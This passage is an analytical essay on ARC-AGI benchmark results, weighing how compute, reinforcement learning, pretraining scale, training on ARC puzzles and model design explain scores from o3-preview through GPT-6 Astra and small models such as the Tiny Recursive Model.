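According to ARC Prize, o3-preview's larger setting used 172 times as much computation as the smaller one, or about 7.4 doublings. Its score on the semi-private set was 11.8 points higher, a gain of 1.6 points per doubling. On the public set, the larger setting used only 86 times as many tokens, for reasons ARC Prize does not explain, and the gain was 1.4 points per doubling. Greenblatt's system gained three points per doubling, but its scores were in the thirties, where there is more room to improve. Each doubling let o3-preview solve about 9% of the tasks still unsolved, compared with 4% to 5% for Greenblatt's system.

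The extra samples account for the smaller part of the rise. With only six samples, o3-preview already scored about 70 points higher than GPT-4o did with a single direct answer.

Prices are a poor measure of how much computation the model used, because ARC Prize has revised them more than once. Its current table lists the six-sample semi-private run at $26 per task, but ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, from mid-2025, lists the same run at $200. The current table also lists the six-sample public run at $167 per task, although that run used fewer tokens per task than the semi-private one. The $167 figure seems to be based on older pricing.

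### How much the ARC training helped

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or 300 tasks. The rules allow this, since the set exists to teach the format. But when ARC Prize published the scores, it had not tested a version without that training, so how much of the score depends on it is unknown. OpenAI staff said that the tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that they did no further tuning for ARC on the final model. As a rough comparison, fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ARC-style puzzles, without test-time training, got it to 18.3% on the public evaluation set, far below o3-preview's 82.8%.

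The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 gives better evidence. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI said this was a different model, with less computation available per task and more tuning for chat and product use. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC, but ARC Prize thinks it probably had some indirect exposure because the tasks are public. It scored 41% on the semi-private set at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, and ARC Prize later recorded 60.8% at high effort.

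Too much changed between the two versions to attribute the 15-point drop to the lack of ARC tasks in training. Still, the released model scored 60.8%, about twelve times GPT-4o's score, without training directly on those tasks. Training on the 300 tasks may have raised o3-preview's score considerably, but it is not the main reason reasoning models overtook GPT-4o.

### The dispute over how o3 works

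Chollet called o3 a "genuine breakthrough" in ARC Prize's December post. He thought that it searches through possible chains of thought, much as a game-playing program searches through possible moves, with a second model probably judging which chains look promising, though he labelled this speculation. His main evidence was that o3 could use tens of millions of tokens on a single task, which he took as a sign that it was exploring and abandoning many paths. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, doubted that o3 still counted as a language model.

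Interconnects, working mainly from the prices that ARC Prize had published, concluded instead that o3 may not need a tree search. The token counts support this view. Dividing 57 million tokens among 1,024 samples gives about 56,000 each, which one model can write in a single uninterrupted stream. If the system then picks the most common answer, it needs neither a tree search nor a judge.

*OpenAI announces new o3 model* (2024) quotes Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, who called o1 "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning and said that o3 came from scaling up that training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, McAleese attributed o3's lead over o1 to this scaling.

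The simpler account seems more likely because it explains the token counts and comes from someone who was in a position to know. It still allows for search in a looser sense, since a model can propose a rule, check it against the examples and drop it within one chain of thought. But it doesn't explain everything. ARC Prize noted in April 2025 that models using a single chain of thought tended to stall at around 30%, well below the released o3's score, and suggested that OpenAI might be using some better form of sampling.

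McAleese's description fits poorly with Chollet's larger conclusion. In September 2024 ARC Prize had judged that o1 memorised reasoning, whereas earlier models memorised answers, and that it was still fitting a curve to its training data. In December Chollet wrote that the o series had fixed language models' inability to recombine what they know, and that o3 proved "architecture is everything". If o3 is o1 with more reinforcement learning, then mostly the amount of training changed between those two verdicts, though not the amount of pretraining.

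Chollet also wrote that nobody could have got these results by throwing more compute at GPT-4. If he meant a larger pretraining run, the direct-prompting scores support him. If he meant more computation per task, Greenblatt's 43% shows that a frozen model of that generation could score far above 5%, though the computation required soon becomes absurd. More compute could also mean reinforcement learning on the same base model. In June 2024, Greenblatt had given a 70% chance that three good engineers with a year and $10 million of computation could fine-tune GPT-4o to outperform typical crowd workers for under $100 per task. The o3 results would settle that forecast only if o3 was built on GPT-4o, and the staff who made statements about reinforcement learning did not name the base model.

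An Interconnects article suggested that o3 might have a new base model, two to five times larger, because that would fit the reported prices. This is weak evidence, given what happened to those prices. The article also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who recalled that developers had scaled up early language models because the small ones weren't smart enough for reinforcement learning from human feedback to work on them. If that also holds for training in long reasoning, a bigger pretraining run could add a lot to a reasoning model's score while adding very little to the score of the base model's direct answers.

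## Whether later models improved without reasoning at test time

Chollet predicted in 2024 that models answering directly would keep doing poorly on puzzles new to them, however large pretraining became. The pure language models that ARC Prize tested in mid-2025 fit that prediction. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 92% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 questions correctly without writing any reasoning. Larger pretraining is one possible cause, but OpenAI changed other things too, and developers had begun training models on ARC puzzles.

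### Pure language models in 2025

In June 2025 ARC Prize published semi-private scores for three pure language models alongside many reasoning models. These are some of them:

| Model | Reasons before answering | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | no | 0.0% | $0.002 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no | 4.4% | $0.0078 |
| Grok 3 | no | 5.5% | $0.0093 |
| Grok 3 Mini (low effort) | yes | 16.5% | $0.0099 |
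| DeepSeek R1 | yes | 15.8% | $0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4 (16K thinking) | yes | 35.7% | $1.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (16K thinking) | yes | 40% | $0.366 |
| o4-mini (high effort) | yes | 58.7% | $0.406 |

Grok 3 is the best evidence about scale. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 12 times as much training compute as GPT-4o, yet it scored 5.5% to GPT-4o's 5%. With only 100 puzzles, chance could hide a real gain of about six points, but not a large one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 14% a year earlier with roughly a thirteenth of Grok 3's estimated compute. Because it reasons before answering, Grok 3 Mini, a smaller model from the same company, scored three times as high as Grok 3 for almost the same price. GPT-4.1-Nano is a small, cheap model, so its score of zero is weak evidence about scale.

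ARC Prize classifies models that don't reason at test time as "base LLMs". Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines the category as single-shot answers from standard language models without extended reasoning, and gives GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 as examples. Many researchers use "base model" more narrowly, for a model that has only been pretrained. Both of ARC Prize's examples are chat models with further training, so even this category doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

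ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (April 2026), which introduced a third version of the test, repeated Chollet's explanation and added that the latest base LLMs, as of March 2026, "still perform poorly on ARC-AGI-1". The passage names no models and gives no scores, but the results for Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick are consistent with it. The nearest check for 2026 is GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that scored 28% on ARC-AGI-1 questions with its reasoning switched off. That is poor compared with crowd workers, who averaged 47.8% on their first attempt at the public evaluation set. But the paper also claims that base LLMs cannot generalise to unseen tasks at all, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 28% unless GPT-5.5 had been trained on similar puzzles.

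### Answering without a chain of thought

The 28% comes from *Think Fast*, a 2026 paper with a suite of tests for what language models can do without a chain of thought. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ran 37 of those tests on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just released.

With GPT-5.5, the experimenters had prevented written reasoning by setting the reasoning effort to "none". With Astra they used the "low" setting and a prompt that told the model not to plan, verify or use scratch space, and to "emit the final answer as the very first token". They counted no hidden reasoning tokens, either in the main run or in the 71,000 samples of a follow-up. They also took eight answers per question from GPT-5.5 and only one from Astra. They don't think these differences affect the results much, and a better prompt is unlikely to explain gaps as large as some of these:

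| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| School exam questions (multiple choice) | 81% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The score on ARC-AGI-1 rose by 64 points, from 28% for GPT-5.5 to 92% for Astra. This was the largest gain in the suite, where the median was 12 points. ARC-AGI-1 had also been unusually hard for GPT-5.5. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task. GPT-5.5 could directly answer about half of the questions that take people three minutes, so one would expect it to solve well over half of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Its lower score suggests that, as Chollet had said, something about the puzzles still made them hard to answer directly in early 2026. Astra's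 score suggests that this difficulty had largely gone by September.

These percentages are not comparable with ARC Prize's. The Astra post lists ARC-AGI-1 among short-answer tests with a single-token output, and a typical output grid does not fit in one token. The post does not describe the format any further, but if the model only had to name one cell, it could score 92% while getting far fewer whole grids right. But guessing the colour of one cell would succeed about one time in ten, and GPT-5.5 got only 1% on ARC-AGI-2, so the questions can't have been that easy to guess. The set has 413 questions, while the two hidden ARC-AGI-1 sets have 200 tasks between them, so many of the questions must come from the public tasks, which have been online since 2019.

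The format is the same for both models, though, and the public tasks were as available online for training GPT-5.5 as for training Astra. The rise from 28% to 92% is therefore better evidence than either score alone.

*Think Fast* also tracks progress over time using the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model answers correctly half the time. Based on models released between 2019 and April 2026, it forecasts that the horizon without a chain of thought could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. It estimates GPT-5.5's horizon at 3 minutes, with an interval of 50 seconds to about an hour. The experimenters' rough estimate for Astra is 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes.

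That estimate depends heavily on an assumption about longer tasks. Astra did so well on the suite that a curve fitted to the short-answer tests alone puts its horizon at 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. The experimenters therefore added ten hypothetical tests, with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every question. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Astra might well have solved some two-hour tasks, in which case 19 minutes is too low. Leaving out the tests on which it scored almost perfectly gives 9 minutes. All three figures are above the forecast for 2028, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular horizon.

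### What changed between GPT-5.5 and Astra

OpenAI attributes Astra to major efforts in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so the comparison does not isolate pretraining. Preventing written reasoning at test time doesn't remove the effects of reinforcement learning, because that training changes the same weights that produce a direct answer. Astra may have learned some skills through written reasoning during training that it can now use when answering directly.

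Some evidence suggests that pretraining contributed. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that models' ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. The finding concerns unwritten reasoning in general, not ARC puzzles, and pretraining can improve through better data or methods as well as scale. Still, it counts somewhat against the view that pretraining mainly adds stored patterns. If better pretraining lets a model carry out more reasoning steps internally, it supplies part of what Chollet thought had to come from elsewhere.

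Astra's design may also differ from GPT-5.5's. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, discusses rumours that Astra is a looped transformer. An ordinary transformer, the network behind most language models, passes each token through its layers once. A looped one passes it through the same layers several times, which allows more steps of calculation before the model writes anything. Raschka questions whether looping has anything to do with hidden chains of thought, and the rumours are weak evidence for what caused Astra's results. Still, the usual distinction between direct answers and test-time methods doesn't clearly cover looped models. A fixed number of loops is part of the model, but a network that loops more often on harder puzzles uses extra computation on the task, in steps that nobody can read.

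Even a model without loops can do computation that it doesn't write out. In their follow-up, the Astra experimenters added a meaningless count ("1, 2, 3...") to the end of each question. The count holds no information about the problem, but the model performs calculations at every token it reads, and these can feed into the answer. Counting to 500 raised Astra's score in competition mathematics from 77% to 89%. It made almost no difference on several other tests, and the experimenters did not report trying it on ARC. A model may not need the count for an ARC puzzle, since the example grids already give it hundreds of tokens over which to calculate.

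A model can also use the answer itself as working space. When it writes out a 235-cell grid, it runs its network at least once for every few cells, and each new cell can build on the earlier ones. Direct prompting on whole grids therefore never limited a model to a single step. This was also true of GPT-4o in 2024, so it does not bias the comparison over time.

A setting named "none" is an even weaker guarantee that a model did not reason. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels of reasoning effort on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In the standard set-up, Astra scored 35.2% at "none" and 17.5% at "low", and the run at "none" cost more than any other. The model could write notes and carry them from one turn to the next, so it could reason in them at any setting. Willison found that Astra did not support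 "none" at all, so it is unclear what the setting turned off. The *Think Fast* procedure is more trustworthy on this point because the experimenters counted the reasoning tokens.

Astra also improved on tasks other than grid puzzles. Subramani found it much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, at answering multi-hop questions without a chain of thought, though it still did badly on some. These questions require the model to work out one fact in order to find the next. Practice on ARC puzzles should not help much with such questions or with chains of look-ups, on which Astra got a perfect score, so it is unlikely to explain the whole change.

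### ARC puzzles in the training data

Training on ARC puzzles could still explain part of Astra's 92%, and developers do train on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected this to say that it had reshuffled the public training and evaluation tasks and trained on a split that drew on both. The scores it reported come from the semi-private set, which it did not train on.

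The evidence for Google is indirect. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC uses these colours for 3 and 6, but the prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC or colours. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as a strong sign that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It shows that Gemini recognised the format, but a model could learn the colour code from public software and discussions of the puzzles, so it doesn't show how much Google trained on the puzzles or whether it did so on purpose.

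A developer could train a model more systematically than by exposing it to the 800 public tasks. The developer could have the model generate and solve new puzzles, check the solutions by computer, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat. After millions of puzzles, almost every hidden task would resemble one in the training data, and the model would need little or no adaptation at test time. ARC Prize believes this has happened with leading reasoning models, "either incidentally or intentionally". If so, direct answers could improve a great deal with no increase in pretraining scale.

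If dense practice got Astra to 92%, it must have worked far better on Astra than on Jack Cole's small language model, which reached only 1% to 2% with similar practice and no test-time training. A larger pretraining run is one plausible reason for the difference.

*PotARCin* (2026) compares results on the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks with results on P-ARC, a separate set of abstract-reasoning tasks. MiniMax M2.5 scored 72.9% on the ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 24.0% on P-ARC, while Claude Opus 4.6 at low effort scored 87.6% and 64.0%. Familiarity with the public tasks would produce a drop like this, but so would P-ARC being harder, and it is difficult to separate the two explanations without knowing how well people do on each set.

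Chollet had said that a score of 80% without training meant to anticipate the test would count against his view. Astra scored above 80% in a different format, and whether it met his condition depends on what OpenAI put in its training data. Chollet's prediction is wrong if OpenAI did not use the kind of loop that ARC Prize describes. If it did, Astra's score does not contradict the prediction, but the prediction then applies to very few models, since the puzzles are no longer new to most of them.

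### Reasoning systems and small models

Reasoning models can now solve almost all of ARC-AGI-1. In May 2025, o4-mini at medium effort scored 41.8% on the semi-private set and o3-mini at high effort scored 34.5%, according to *ARC-AGI-2*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 98.5% in June 2026, and by late November ten entries from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had exactly that score. So many models stopping at the same score suggests that the remaining tasks are ambiguous or faulty.

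These scores can't show that large pretraining is sufficient, because all these companies also use reinforcement learning and long reasoning. The smaller models are better evidence on whether it is necessary. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 87.5% in August 2026. It has 27 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as LLaMA-65B, which had solved 5 of the 400 public evaluation tasks by direct answer. The bigger model also had little or no advantage in two pairs of 2025 reasoning models. With high effort, o4-mini came within about two points of o3, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher than the more expensive Opus 4 with the same thinking budget.

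A high score with reasoning thus doesn't require a very large number of parameters. But a model with few parameters can still have a large pretraining run, because scale also depends on the amount of data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a 27-billion-parameter model trained on 30 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a recent model, would use about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would be an eighth of the estimate for GPT-4o but 16 times the figure for GPT-3. Developers also often train small models on the output of larger ones, which passes on some of the benefit of the larger models' pretraining.

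Size, or something correlated with it, still seems to matter on harder puzzles. Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 95.8% for GPT-6.2, although the two were only 11 points apart on ARC-AGI-1. Not every new model does well on ARC-AGI-1 either. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 53.5% in July 2026, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 22.7% in October.

The Tiny Recursive Model does away with language pretraining entirely. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau built it in 2025 with 7 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the Llama models that teams had adapted for the 2024 competition. It learns from grid puzzles and answers by running a small network over its own draft repeatedly to improve it. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, roughly eight times Grok 3's score. Its paper won first prize in the paper category of the contest that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes.

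Language pretraining is therefore unnecessary for a middling score. But the Tiny Recursive Model trained on the example pairs from the tasks on which Jolicoeur-Martineau tested it. This resembles test-time training, so the model is a poor comparison for a frozen model's direct answers. It can also solve only the kind of puzzle it trained on. Chollet's 2019 objection to skill gained through unlimited practice applies equally to the Tiny Recursive Model and to a large language model that practised on millions of ARC puzzles before the test.
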